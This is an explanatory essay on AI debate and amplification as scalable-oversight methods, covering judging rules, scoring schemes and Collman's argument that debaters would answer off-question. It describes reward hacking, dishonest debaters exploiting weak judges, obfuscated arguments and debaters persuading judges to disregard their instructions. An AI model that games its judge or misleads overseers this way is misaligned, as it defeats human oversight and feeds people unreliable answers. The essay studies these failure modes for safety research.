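# Correct answers and important answers: what judges reward in AI debate and amplification

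## What do debate and amplification ask a judge to do?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and both systems learn from the verdict. Amplification, a closely related proposal, has a person answer a hard question by asking AI assistants smaller questions, and then trains a new assistant to reproduce the result. Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both in 2018. Both are part of scalable oversight, research on how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

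A debater trained on a judge's verdicts learns to say whatever wins, so what it tells people depends on what the judge rewards. That might be the correct answer to the question, or it might be the information the judge thinks is most worth having.

### Why ordinary feedback runs out

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by the source of the training signal. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. Designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network is "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do the job or take in enough of it to judge another's attempt. Results may show after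 some years whether an attempt worked, but learning from such delayed feedback is very slow. Developers then fall back on a proxy such as user-reported satisfaction, which a system can raise by manipulating the users.

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate experiments of late 2019, gives the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect physics. In AI systems, this problem is usually called reward hacking. The system gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors while doing the task no better, or worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), point out that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the system being trained, which is the case that scalable oversight has to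 deal with.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using AI systems to point out subtle flaws that a human judge may miss. One system gives an answer, and a second points out flaws in it. The first can then point out flaws in the criticism, and so on until the judge has enough information to decide.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
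3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as Irving and colleagues' example, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Debaters choose what to argue for, so the rules don't force anyone to defend a falsehood. A debater can even win by admitting ignorance, if it can defend that admission against an opponent who claims to know.

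Training uses self-play, the method by which the program AlphaZero learned Go. Copies of one model argue both sides, and the judge's verdicts train the model towards whatever won. Beth Barnes, one of the OpenAI researchers, stressed in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that a single debate gives no particular reason to trust the winner. The verdict matters as a training signal because it affects how the debaters behave later. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, so a user may never see an argument.

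The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope that, if the claim holds, two debaters under optimal play, each using the best available strategy for winning, will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play will come close to such strategies. They present the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

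"AI safety via debate" argues that a short debate could be enough because the debaters do not have to lay out the whole case. The full justification for an answer is a tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, far too large to read. Two strong debaters follow only the branch on which they disagree, and the judge decides the claim at the end of it. In Go, for example, an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score when the game is over.

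Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If H answers a question q directly, it can handle the class of problems called P. If H only checks an answer x that a powerful system supplies, the condition for "yes" becomes ∃x H(q, x), and the class becomes NP. If an opponent can then give any reply y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the first debater must find an x that survives every y. With a polynomial number of turns, optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The judge in this theorem is a fixed procedure that outputs only true or false,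 so a debater cannot win by offering a more important fact about something else.

Evidence for the central claim was thin in 2018. Irving and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits, using a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image as the judge. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if it did not. Neither player could lie about a pixel, which makes the test much easier for the honest player than an argument in English. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, later reported a problem for the claim in debates between people. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest side cannot find, even though it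 knows the conclusion is wrong. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

### Narrowing the dispute

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, people played the debaters and argued over physics puzzles before judges who found them confusing. Free-form debate went badly because the dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered attention away from the weak part of the argument. Barnes and colleagues responded with a recursion rule, in which a dispute about one claim turns into a dispute about a smaller claim, and the outcome of the smaller dispute decides the game.

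In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims, and then each raises objections to the other's claims. The debater who faces an objection can concede or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the entire subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. As a precaution, the experimenters let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. The rounds continue until the debaters reach a set limit or have nothing left to dispute, and then the judge decides.

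Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The dishonest debater says nine, and the honest one says eight. A false total must include a false count for some part of the range, so the honest debater looks for that part and finds that the opponent has counted five primes up to 10, where there are four. The next round narrows the dispute to the primes between 5 and 10, where the dishonest debater claims two and the honest one claims one. The dishonest debater can't reach two by counting 5 itself, because of cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy has already said that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, where 7 is the only prime.

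In local judging, the judge decides one contested claim without seeing the rest of the debate. The 2019 rules came close to this. Judges could read earlier rounds to find out what the words in the last round meant, but they had to judge only the last round. Irving and colleagues had already imagined a stricter version, in which a debate has a hundred statements and the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this limit doesn't make the judge less powerful, but Irving and colleagues suspected that real people would make more mistakes. Barnes and Christiano found that local judging can miss a misleading overall impression created by claims that are each correct. They added to every round the question of which answer is better given everything said in that round, so that an honest debater could dispute the misleading impression next.

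### Amplification and HCH

Christiano and colleagues describe amplification as a loop between a human expert, H, and a model, X, with no opponents. The expert receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion and asks X to answer it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the expert answers the original question. X then trains on the pairs of questions and final answers, learning to produce directly what the expert produced with help, and the loop repeats with the improved X as the assistant.

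At first X answers at random, so the expert in effect works alone. X learns to answer simple questions first. The expert can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, X learns those too, and the expert with assistants stays a little ahead of X alone. To save the expert's time, Christiano and colleagues train another model to predict which subquestions the expert would ask and how the expert would combine the replies, and they use this model to generate X's training data. They tested the process on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, and X learned them almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm took the expert's place, so these tests don't show whether people can break up real questions this way.

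*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name imitative amplification for the version in which the model copies the answers. Christiano and colleagues also allow for a version in which the expert and assistants together supply a reward for the model to maximise, which plainly makes the expert a judge. The expert's judging is harder to see in the copying version, but there is no outside measure of a good answer, so the expert sets the standard by how they combine the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues remark that this usually involves value judgements as well as facts.

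HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of the loop. In HCH, a person can put questions to copies of herself, each of whom can question further copies, and so on without end. HCH's answer is what the person at the top says after hearing back from the rest. Barnes explained to Filan that a model imitating a person with assistants imitates a tree two levels deep, the next model imitates a deeper tree, and the process approaches the whole of HCH. Nobody can run HCH itself, but it defines a good answer as what a person would say with vastly more time and help. Its proponents hope that if everyone in the tree tries to give a good answer, people can trust the tree's answers. Every copy also chooses which questions to pass down, and so which matters anyone looks into.

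### Who, or what, gives the verdict

Irving and colleagues had a human judge in mind, but training needs more verdicts than people have time to give, so they proposed a reward predictor, a model that learns from a sample of human verdicts and then judges most debates. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, also names people, or models that learn from sparse human judgements, as the eventual judges. The predictor can be less capable than the debaters as long as judging is easier than debating. It needs new human verdicts as the debaters change their style, and if it predicts well, it rewards what the humans would reward and repeats their mistakes.

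In much recent work, the judge is a separate model that has not learned from human verdicts on debates. Kenton and colleagues had a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge a stronger model on competition-style mathematics, and kept the judge unchanged throughout. The stronger model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward r is the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has a similar design, in which a weaker judge sees a problem, a stronger model's proposed answer and, in the debate condition, a critic's argument. What such a judge rewards depends on its own training and its prompt.

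Findings about one kind of judge may not apply to another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The share of people who picked the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = .068).

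### True, on the question, important

A judge's verdict can depend on whether a statement is true, whether it answers the question, and how much it matters. One sample question in Irving and colleagues' paper is "Should we interview Eve?", which the debaters receive with her résumé and links to her past work. If one debater says yes because her last two projects match the job, and they do, that answer is both direct and true. "No, she invented her degree" would also be a direct answer, and would matter a great deal, but it is false if Eve has the degree. "Her résumé uses two typefaces" is true but hardly matters. Now suppose the other debater says, truthfully, that an intruder is copying every applicant's records from the company's hiring system. This doesn't help the employer decide whether to interview Eve, but most employers would rather hear it than any opinion on whom to interview. It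 is an off-question answer, meaning information that a debater offers in place of a direct answer because it is supposed to matter more.

Instructions to judges differ in which of these properties they cover. Kenton and colleagues' judge decides whether the final answer to a set problem is correct, so the verdict depends on truth and relevance to the question but not on importance. In the 2019 experiments, the judge had to say whether a claim together with an objection was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. Barnes and Christiano later stopped asking whether claims were true, since that is notoriously unclear for some sentences ("The King of France is bald"), and asked which answer to a question was better. This still ties the judgment to a question, but "better" can cover much more than accuracy. The original instruction, to reward the most useful true thing, does not mention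 the question. Irving and colleagues even suggest telling judges to punish a debater whom the opponent has shown to be misleading, whether or not the debate then resolves its original question.

Joe Collman, who helped OpenAI develop its structured debates, starts from this gap in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*. He describes a tension between a human's approval of a solution to a narrow task and the same human's approval of many other things. The employer faces this tension after hearing about both Eve's projects and the intruder. Unless she takes "useful" to mean useful for deciding about Eve, her instructions give her no reason to prefer the debater who answered the question.

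## What does a verdict reward besides truth?

The instruction to reward the most useful true thing is worded differently in the abstract of Irving and colleagues' paper, where the winner is whoever gave "the most true, useful information". Under both wordings, the judge has to reward truth and usefulness together, with no guidance on how much of one to give up for the other. In their main example, a question about a holiday, the verdict depends mostly on usefulness.

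### Alaska or Bali

The question is "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A person could go to either place, so neither answer is false and the judge has to pick the better one. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it believes no further statement would change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues don't end it when the judge feels ready to decide, because this judge might have felt ready after the second statement and again after the third, each time without knowing a fact that mattered.

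Competition between debaters is supposed to select the best of many acceptable answers. Suppose Alice and Bob each recommend a vacation destination to a judge who can rank any two. If Alice opens with anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice can win only by opening with the best. Two statements are enough, however many destinations there are. But "best" means the destination the judge ranks highest once the debaters have supplied the relevant facts. A judge who hates heat would train the debaters to say Alaska. The judge's passport status is a matter of fact, but it affects the verdict only because this judge wants to travel soon.

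A debater can give the best answer and still lose if it comes too late. If Alice proposed Alaska, Bob countered with Bali, and Alice then said "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues would have the judge rule for Bob, even if Hawaii beats both other places, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. They accept that this would be odd in a conversation between people, who learn from each other as they talk. The verdict is meant to train debaters to open with their best answer, which they would have less reason to do if they could switch later without penalty.

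Alice could also say that Alaska and Bali are too different for anyone to rank with confidence. To beat that answer, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by an advantage of Alaska the judge considers incomparable to it. Irving and colleagues add that a debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. Developers would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance, but they might miss a debater who answered confidently when it should have admitted ignorance, if the opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

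### The honest judge

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) asked other researchers on the AI Alignment Forum how a judge should decide a debate. He doubted that debate would work, even assuming that pointing out problems in an argument is easier than crafting a misleading one. A judging rule has to make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. It also has to give useful feedback long before training reaches that equilibrium, and people have to be able to follow it both when the debaters are bad and when they are very good.

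Under the simplest rule, the judge honestly picks the side that seems more likely to be right. Demski tested this rule on an imaginary case in which people can add only two numbers at a time and want an AI system to add a long list. Debaters are supposed to learn to state the total and the sums of the two halves, so that the dispute can narrow as in the prime-counting debate. With a thousand numbers, the narrowing takes about ten steps.

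An honest judge gives the debaters little reason to learn this. Early in training, their claims are unreliable, so a transcript contains many sums the judge has no reason to believe and one or two it can check. Exposing an opponent's lie doesn't help much either, because when both debaters are poor, one debater's lie is only weak evidence that the other's total is right, and an honest judge won't rule for a debater just for exposing it. Late in training, the judge expects the first debater to be right, because it answers first and can take the true answer. The judge then discounts the second debater's attacks and stops checking the first debater's claims. Demski granted that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he wanted to see an argument for it.

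Demski also considered two stricter rules. In high-school debating, any statement, including a refutation, stands unless someone refutes it. Demski rejected this rule because it rewards whoever gets the last word. Under the other rule, the first debater to say something that the judge comes to see is false loses, and if neither does, the judge rules honestly. This makes it safest to say as little as possible, as Demski showed in a parody. The first debater says a sum is 92 and offers no support. The second says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie but refuses to say where the error is, because any further number would give the opponent something to attack. The judge can't check the whole sum, so he relies on the expectation that the first speaker is usually right and declares the first debater the winner.

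### What an unchallenged statement is worth

Paul Christiano answered by telling judges how much to believe a statement that nobody has challenged. If N steps of debate remain and neither side has challenged anything, the judge gives the best answer, assuming that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a debate of length N. If no steps remain, the judge makes a best guess. If someone challenges a claim, OpenAI's 2019 recursion rule applies. Under Christiano's scheme, the first debater in Demski's parody loses, because a debater who justifies an answer beats one who neither justifies its own nor challenges the other's.

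The assumption is false at the start of training, as Christiano said. Even at the end, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. He said that how much a judge can infer when two different answers are both defensible at a given length is an open research question. Near the end of a debate, the judge should infer very little. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no steps left, the judge should accept it only if Y, Z and the inference are self-evident. Otherwise "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X", so this rule can reward a debater for stating the right degree of confidence.

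OpenAI's judges used a looser standard, under which they assumed that both debaters' answers were reasonable. Christiano reported that "the more helpful debater usually wins". This was usually the debater whose arguments were simple enough to settle in the steps available, while the other's arguments would have been just as reasonable with the opposite conclusion. Under the written rules, to which Christiano referred Demski, the judge must also assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater the judge catches lying should therefore lose, which is the penalty missing from Demski's honest judging. Barnes and colleagues preferred this rule to weighing the overall strength of two arguments because they thought lies were much easier to detect.

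Barnes and colleagues also doubted other parts of their instructions to judges. When a debate ended with every objection conceded, judges were to assume that they would probably have accepted those objections after a full debate. The researchers were "pretty sure" that this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success. The honest side should contest it only if that improves its own chances, so a concession may be tactical and give the judge little evidence about the objection's merits. They also worried that a judge who prefers complete honesty to dishonesty may not prefer a small lie to a large one, in which case a debater early in training would not be rewarded for telling smaller lies.

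### Paying debaters by probability

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the honest judge. If wins and losses alone teach too little at first, she suggested, developers could begin by training the system on debates between people, or give it other data from which it could learn to predict human behaviour, including the judge's rulings. Kosoy also proposed a more precise payment. The judge states a probability p1 that the first debater's answer is correct and a probability p2 that the second's is. The rewards are then

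R1 = p1 − p2 and R2 = p2 − p1.

The rewards add up to zero and each lies between −1 and 1. Irving and colleagues had suggested scores on the same scale, though their aim was to discourage gambling. If only winning counts, a debater who is behind has nothing to lose by gambling, for example by misleading the judge. Graded scores penalize gambles that make the average outcome worse.

Kosoy expected both debaters to answer honestly under optimal play. Demski replied that they would then often give the same answer, and both would receive zero. They could agree well before their answers were any good, because they are copies of one network. If the judge broke ties in favour of the first debater, the second could win only by giving a different answer, so its best response to a correct answer would be a plausible lie.

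Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought ordinary training techniques could deal with this. Developers could throw out debates with matching answers and replace them with new ones, and if nearly all the answers matched, training was probably finished. They could also pay a bonus for varied answers and phase it out during training. Demski came to agree that some version of this would probably work. Kosoy pointed out that a zero reward doesn't stop a learning algorithm from trying other answers, though she conceded that debaters who agree have no reason to look for holes in each other's answers.

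She then found a problem that remains even when the debaters are treated alike. As answers improve, the judge may get used to giving high probabilities and stop reading closely. Her remedy uses four agents. Two agents, A1 and A2, write answers, and a coin that only they can see makes one the proponent and the other the opponent. The proponent's reward is the probability the judge gives its answer, and the opponent's is minus that same probability. The other two, B1 and B2, argue over the answers for rewards of p1 − p2 and p2 − p1, where p1 and p2 are the judge's probabilities for the two answers. B1 and B2 can't see the coin, so they can't prove to the judge which answer is the proponent's.

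None of these repairs addresses what the rule rewards. On a free-form question, p1 and p2 don't have to add up to 1, since two different answers can both be correct. If one answer implies another, the implied answer is at least as probable. For example, "the cause was a fault in the wiring or the pump" can't be less likely than "the cause was a fault in the wiring". So if a debater weakens its answer, a consistent judge will never assign it a lower probability and will usually assign it a higher one, as long as the judge still counts it as an answer.

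### The bridge with a bad joint

Suppose, in an example not taken from the 2020 discussion, that an engineer asks what is wrong with a bridge design. The first debater says "it could be improved". The second names a joint that will fail under load. After the debate, the judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.80, because the case against the joint depends on a calculation the judge can't fully check. Under Kosoy's rule, the first debater receives 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19 and the second receives −0.19. Training would move both debaters towards vague answers like the first, which don't help the engineer.

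If the judge multiplies each probability by how useful the answer would be if it were correct, with a weight of 1 for "it could be improved" and 50 for the joint, the scores become 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and 0.80 × 50 = 40. The second debater then wins by 39.01. Any weight above about 1.24 for the joint would reverse the result.

Most engineers would prefer the second verdict, but it depends on the weight of 50, which no fact about the bridge determines. The judge chose it by considering how bad a collapse would be and how easily someone else might find the fault. With that weight, the claim about the joint beats the trivial remark whenever its probability exceeds 0.0198, so a debater could win with an alarm that is 97% likely to be false. The judge can guard against this by deducting points for false alarms. If the deduction is 10 points, the expected score at a probability of 0.80 is 0.80 × 50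 − 0.20 × 10 = 38, and at 0.03 it is 0.03 × 50 − 0.97 × 10 = −8.2. The improbable alarm now loses, but the size of the deduction is another judgement about what matters.

Scoring truth alone keeps such judgements out of the verdict but favours safe trivialities. Scoring usefulness instead rewards the warning the engineer needs, but it also lets the judge's priorities decide the winner. The arithmetic doesn't limit the weights to answers about the bridge, so a judge could give a weight of 5,000 to news about an unrelated subject. Collman's question-ignoring argument begins from this possibility.

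Kosoy could reply that "it could be improved" isn't a correct answer, because anyone who asks what is wrong with a design wants to hear about its serious faults. This is a fair reading of the question, and it would bring p1 close to zero. But the judge then has to decide which faults are serious, so judging whether an answer is correct includes judging whether it is useful. Likewise, "Alaska" can have a probability of being correct only if the holiday question means "Which place would be best for me?", and that probability already depends on the traveller's tastes.

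Demski's later essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes that the judge score each objection separately. A debater gains 1 point for an objection that seems to defeat the previous argument, and the other debater loses 2. In his example, a person asks what to do with $100, and one debater suggests a kitten. The other points out that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes, so both finish on −1. Demski meant the unequal scores to make conceding more attractive than trying to win back a lost point with a bad argument. Shah objected that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play under any scoring. Demski acknowledged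 that he had not given much of an argument for the unequal scores.

The rule may help defend against lying, but the verdict still depends on how important each objection is. Even if an objection about the kitten or the doughnuts is true, the judge has to decide whether it is decisive for someone with $100 to spend.

### Debaters with different questions

Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the shared question. In Demski's account, which Demski warned was probably simpler than Garrabrant's own version, each debate starts from two assertions that may be unrelated. Each assertion has a defender and a critic. The defender of the first is on a team with the critic of the second, and the other two form the opposing team. The judge decides which team argued better. Since the two assertions will almost never be the same, the problem of matching answers disappears.

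A model trained in this way has learned to defend assertions, so users have to phrase their requests as assertions. For example, they might ask it to defend the statement "I will build a rocket by following the first suggestion you make in defence of this statement." To defend the statement well, the model has to make a suggestion worth following.

Shah agreed that the case for safety didn't require debaters to answer the same question, because it rests on two evenly matched debaters having reason to find flaws in each other's arguments. Demski thought the usual format hides how hard it is to compare answers. The judge may have to decide whether two answers differ, whether they exclude each other, and which is better when they share no concepts. A question about irrigation might get one answer about the flow of water and another about who should pay for the canals. Shah accepted this but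 maintained that comparing answers to the same question is meaningfully easier, even if still hard.

Under the proposal, debaters don't choose their assertions, so they can't give a trivial answer such as "it could be improved", although a team may be lucky enough to draw something easy to defend. If the judge rewards only the quality of argument, the verdict doesn't reflect an answer's importance or directly test whether it is the best one available. If the judge also rewards usefulness, a claim about bridges may compete with a claim about vaccines, and the judge has to rank the two subjects. Kosoy doubted that the proposal would help with her own worry, that a judge will get used to good answers and stop checking them.

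### Yes or no

Much of the disagreement arose because Kosoy had assumed a yes/no question, with one debater arguing for each side, while Demski had in mind the free-form questions of the 2018 paper. If exactly one of two opposite answers is correct, p2 equals 1 − p1, and the first debater's reward becomes 2p1 − 1. For example, if the question is whether the joint will fail under load and the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.80, the debater arguing "yes" gets a reward of 0.60. Neither side can gain by being vague, because whoever wrote the question fixed both answers. But someone had to suspect the joint before they could ask about it. Similarly, if the holiday question is whether to choose Bali or Alaska, the answer can never be Hawaii.

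Demski agreed that assigned sides greatly reduced his objections to the honest judge. But one debater then has to argue for the wrong answer, so the developers can no longer hope for two truthful debaters. Success instead means that the judge, given enough time, usually sees through the false side. Irving and colleagues had chosen not to assign sides, partly to avoid training any system to deceive. Another difficulty, which Demski credited to Misha Yagudin, is that the best answer to a yes/no question is often "it depends" or "both are wrong". A debater with an assigned side can't give that answer, even though it may be the most useful one for a person whose question rests on a mistake.

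Later designs mix the two kinds of question. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes copies of a model that argue for yes and no or for alternative answers. Kenton and colleagues ask the judge a yes/no question about a free-form solution. This suits competition mathematics, where a vague remark doesn't count as a solution. But if the task were to comment on a bridge, the same judge might accept "it could be improved" as correct.

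Shah later gave an informal description of debate, which Stein-Perlman posted. In it, a model produces two outputs of any kind, and each debater argues that its assigned output is better. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and the original model is trained to prefer the winning output. The debaters' sides are fixed, but as in the comparison between Alaska and Bali, the judge needs some view of what the output is for to decide which is better.

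It may be impossible to separate a question from a view of what matters. In the discussion beneath the account by Barnes and colleagues, a member of the team suggested that there is really only one question, "what should I do?", and that its meaning depends on how the person asking would clarify it. If someone who asks where to go on holiday means that question, then telling them their house is flooding is a better answer than suggesting Bali.

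## Why might a judge reward something other than an answer?

Joe Collman published the question-ignoring argument in January 2021, in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*. Like Demski, he first asked which instructions to give the judge. He then decided that the judge's actual behavior mattered more, because a judge can disregard instructions and a very capable debater can supply reasons to disregard them. He concluded that, under optimal play, a human judge who cares about consequences will usually reward answers that don't address the question. Collman was more than 99% confident of this. He was about 70% sure that he hadn't overlooked a trivial fix and that developers couldn't safely ignore the problem.

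Collman considers debates in which the answers are free-form text and a human decides the winner, and assumes that debate otherwise works, so the judge comes to believe only true statements, gets a balanced view and isn't manipulated. Even then, Collman argues, believing that a response is the better answer is different from deciding that it should win.

### The premises

The argument has five premises.

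1. A consequentialist judge, meaning one who chooses a verdict by its expected effects on the world, always has an unstated question in mind: which verdict would be best by my own values?
2. When enough is at stake, the judge acts on that unstated question and sets the instructions aside.
3. Under optimal play, enough is always at stake, because timely information from the best possible debater has enormous value.
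4. The most valuable information usually has nothing to do with the question that somebody happened to ask.
5. A debater can persuade the judge to reward this information because of what the verdict will teach the debaters to say in future.

In Collman's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and Alice says 4. Bob describes a plan that people could act on immediately to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe), and argues convincingly that rewarding him would be best by the judge's own values. The instructions tell the judge to select the response that best answers the question, which is clearly Alice's. But a judge who accepts Bob's argument thinks that choosing Alice would do far less good than choosing Bob.

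Many people who aren't strict consequentialists follow rules in ordinary cases but break them when a life is in danger, and the second premise requires no more than that of the judge. The third premise is more demanding, and Collman distinguishes two meanings of optimal play. A debater with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power would always have something momentous to report, but one that only makes the best use of limited knowledge might know nothing worth more than the answer. The argument is therefore less certain for real systems.

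The fourth premise compares a direct answer with everything else the debater could say, so it can hold even if people already ask about what matters. A doctor asks about a patient because the patient is ill, which makes a direct answer more valuable, but a warning about an epidemic could still be more valuable than that answer.

### Limited space

Bob could have said "4, and by the way" before describing his plan, which would have satisfied both the instructions and the judge's wider concerns. Collman's reply assumes that the rules cap an answer at k bits, where a bit is the information in one choice between two possibilities. The judge is then implicitly asking which k bits would improve the world most if selected, and any bits Bob uses for arithmetic are unavailable for the plan. Collman guesses that, for most questions, optimal debaters would use no bits on a direct answer.

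He allows one exception. The question supplies some context, so Bob can convey information about its subject more briefly, writing "4" instead of "2 + 2 = 4". This can affect the outcome if the information is worth including only at the shorter length.

The sum is a poor example for Collman's guess because its answer is so short. Suppose the cap is 1,000 characters and the judge values a plan of that length at 1,000 points, or about one point per character. Writing "4" takes one character away from the plan, so Bob loses about one point. If the judge gives even 20 points for keeping answers connected to questions, Bob scores higher by including it. But if an engineer asks for a bridge inspection plan, the answer might take 600 characters, and Bob would lose about 600 points by including it. Bob therefore has the most reason to drop the answer when it is long, unless the answer is itself very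 valuable.

A tighter cap also reduces what Bob can offer. One commenter on Collman's post thought that debaters with very little space couldn't convey a complex new plan, only small hints, such as which step to try next in a mathematical problem someone had nearly solved. In that case, the commenter thought, judges might well follow the rules.

After the opening answers, a debater can use each turn to strengthen a claim it has already made or to add new information that the judge will value. Suppose a claim would be worth 1,000 points if true, and further argument would raise the judge's confidence in it from 50% to 60%, adding 100 points in expectation. A new claim worth 400 points, which the judge believes at 30%, would add 120, so the debater makes the new claim instead. Collman expects the transcript, in the limit, to fill up with very valuable claims, each supported only until the next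 claim becomes a better use of the space.

### The judge can read both answers

Another commenter objected that the judge sees Bob's plan whoever wins, and can act on it after ruling for Alice. The commenter expected to do this, naming "4" as the correct answer while taking a keen interest in the plan. On this view, the plan's value gives the judge no direct reason to reward Bob, because choosing a winner and using the plan are separate decisions.

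Collman agreed that there was no direct reason. His argument depends on the fifth premise, that the verdict is a training signal. If Alice wins, the debaters learn to answer sums, and next time there may be no plan in the transcript for the judge to read. If Bob wins, they learn to volunteer whatever is most useful. Even if Bob only cares about winning this debate, pointing out the effect on later ones is a good way to persuade a judge who cares about them.

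A third commenter wondered whether this required an unusually philosophical judge, and compared it to Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a predictor has put a million dollars in a box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone and leave a second box holding a thousand dollars. Similarly, the debaters provide valuable information only if they expect the judge to reward it. The commenter suggested that a judge who didn't think about choices in this way would pick the correct answer.

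Collman replied with an analogy that doesn't need decision theory. The people who write the questions, the judge and the debaters are all in one building that is on fire and about to fall off a cliff, with a high risk of an elephant stampede. The people either don't know about these threats or are ignoring them, and the question is "What time should we have lunch?" Alice says there is a fire, and persuades the judge that this is true and that there are many other serious threats. Bob says one o'clock would be best. The judge can reason that whatever led Alice to mention the fire will probably lead her to mention the next danger too, and that lunch hardly matters by comparison. Collman thought that very few people, if any, would still rule for Bob.

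The fire analogy makes the training signal easy to grasp, but the judge's decision is harder in most debates. A judge can check for smoke, and everyone in the building agrees about what to do in a fire, whereas a plan to reduce existential risk may take years to test. The analogy supports the claim that people will break a rule in an emergency they can verify, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an emergency they know about only from a debater.

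The training-signal argument is also weaker once training is over. The third commenter expected debaters to keep ignoring questions out of habit, because training had rewarded it. Collman expected them to stop if they knew that training had ended and had no other convincing argument for an off-question answer. He reasoned that a system able to answer hard questions in new situations should also be able to work out how to debate after training. His main concern was behaviour during training, so neither prediction affects the central claim.

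Collman briefly considered whether a debater could bribe the judge within a single debate, by promising valuable information in one branch in return for a win in another. He doubted it would work in the formats he knew. Both debaters can usually offer the same information, and a judge who can override an early reward with a larger later one hasn't made a binding commitment.

### How confident the judge must be

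A simple inequality shows how the competing considerations combine. Let

- p be the judge's credence in Bob's claim, meaning the probability the judge gives it;
- b be the value of encouraging such answers in later debates, if the claim is true;
- a be the value of rewarding the direct answer;
- c be the cost of weakening the link between questions and answers.

A consequentialist judge who can read both answers rules for Bob if

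pb > a + c.

Take a = 1, since little depends on a sum, and let c = 20 and b = 1,000. These are invented numbers on the judge's own scale of value. Bob wins if p is greater than 21/1,000, or 2.1%, so the judge can reward him even while thinking he is almost certainly wrong.

Now suppose people receive only the winner's answer. A verdict for Alice then also loses Bob's plan, so the judge adds the plan's own value, v = 500, to b. The condition becomes p(b + v) > a + c, and the threshold falls to 21/1,500, or 1.4%. So hiding the loser's answer strengthens Bob's case, but most of his advantage in this example remains when the judge can read everything.

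The thresholds are so low partly because the inequality, unlike the final scoring of the bridge debate, deducts nothing for false alarms. If encouraging a false claim does harm d, and people can again read both answers, the judge should rule for Bob only if

pb − (1 − p)d > a + c, or p > (a + c + d)/(b + d).

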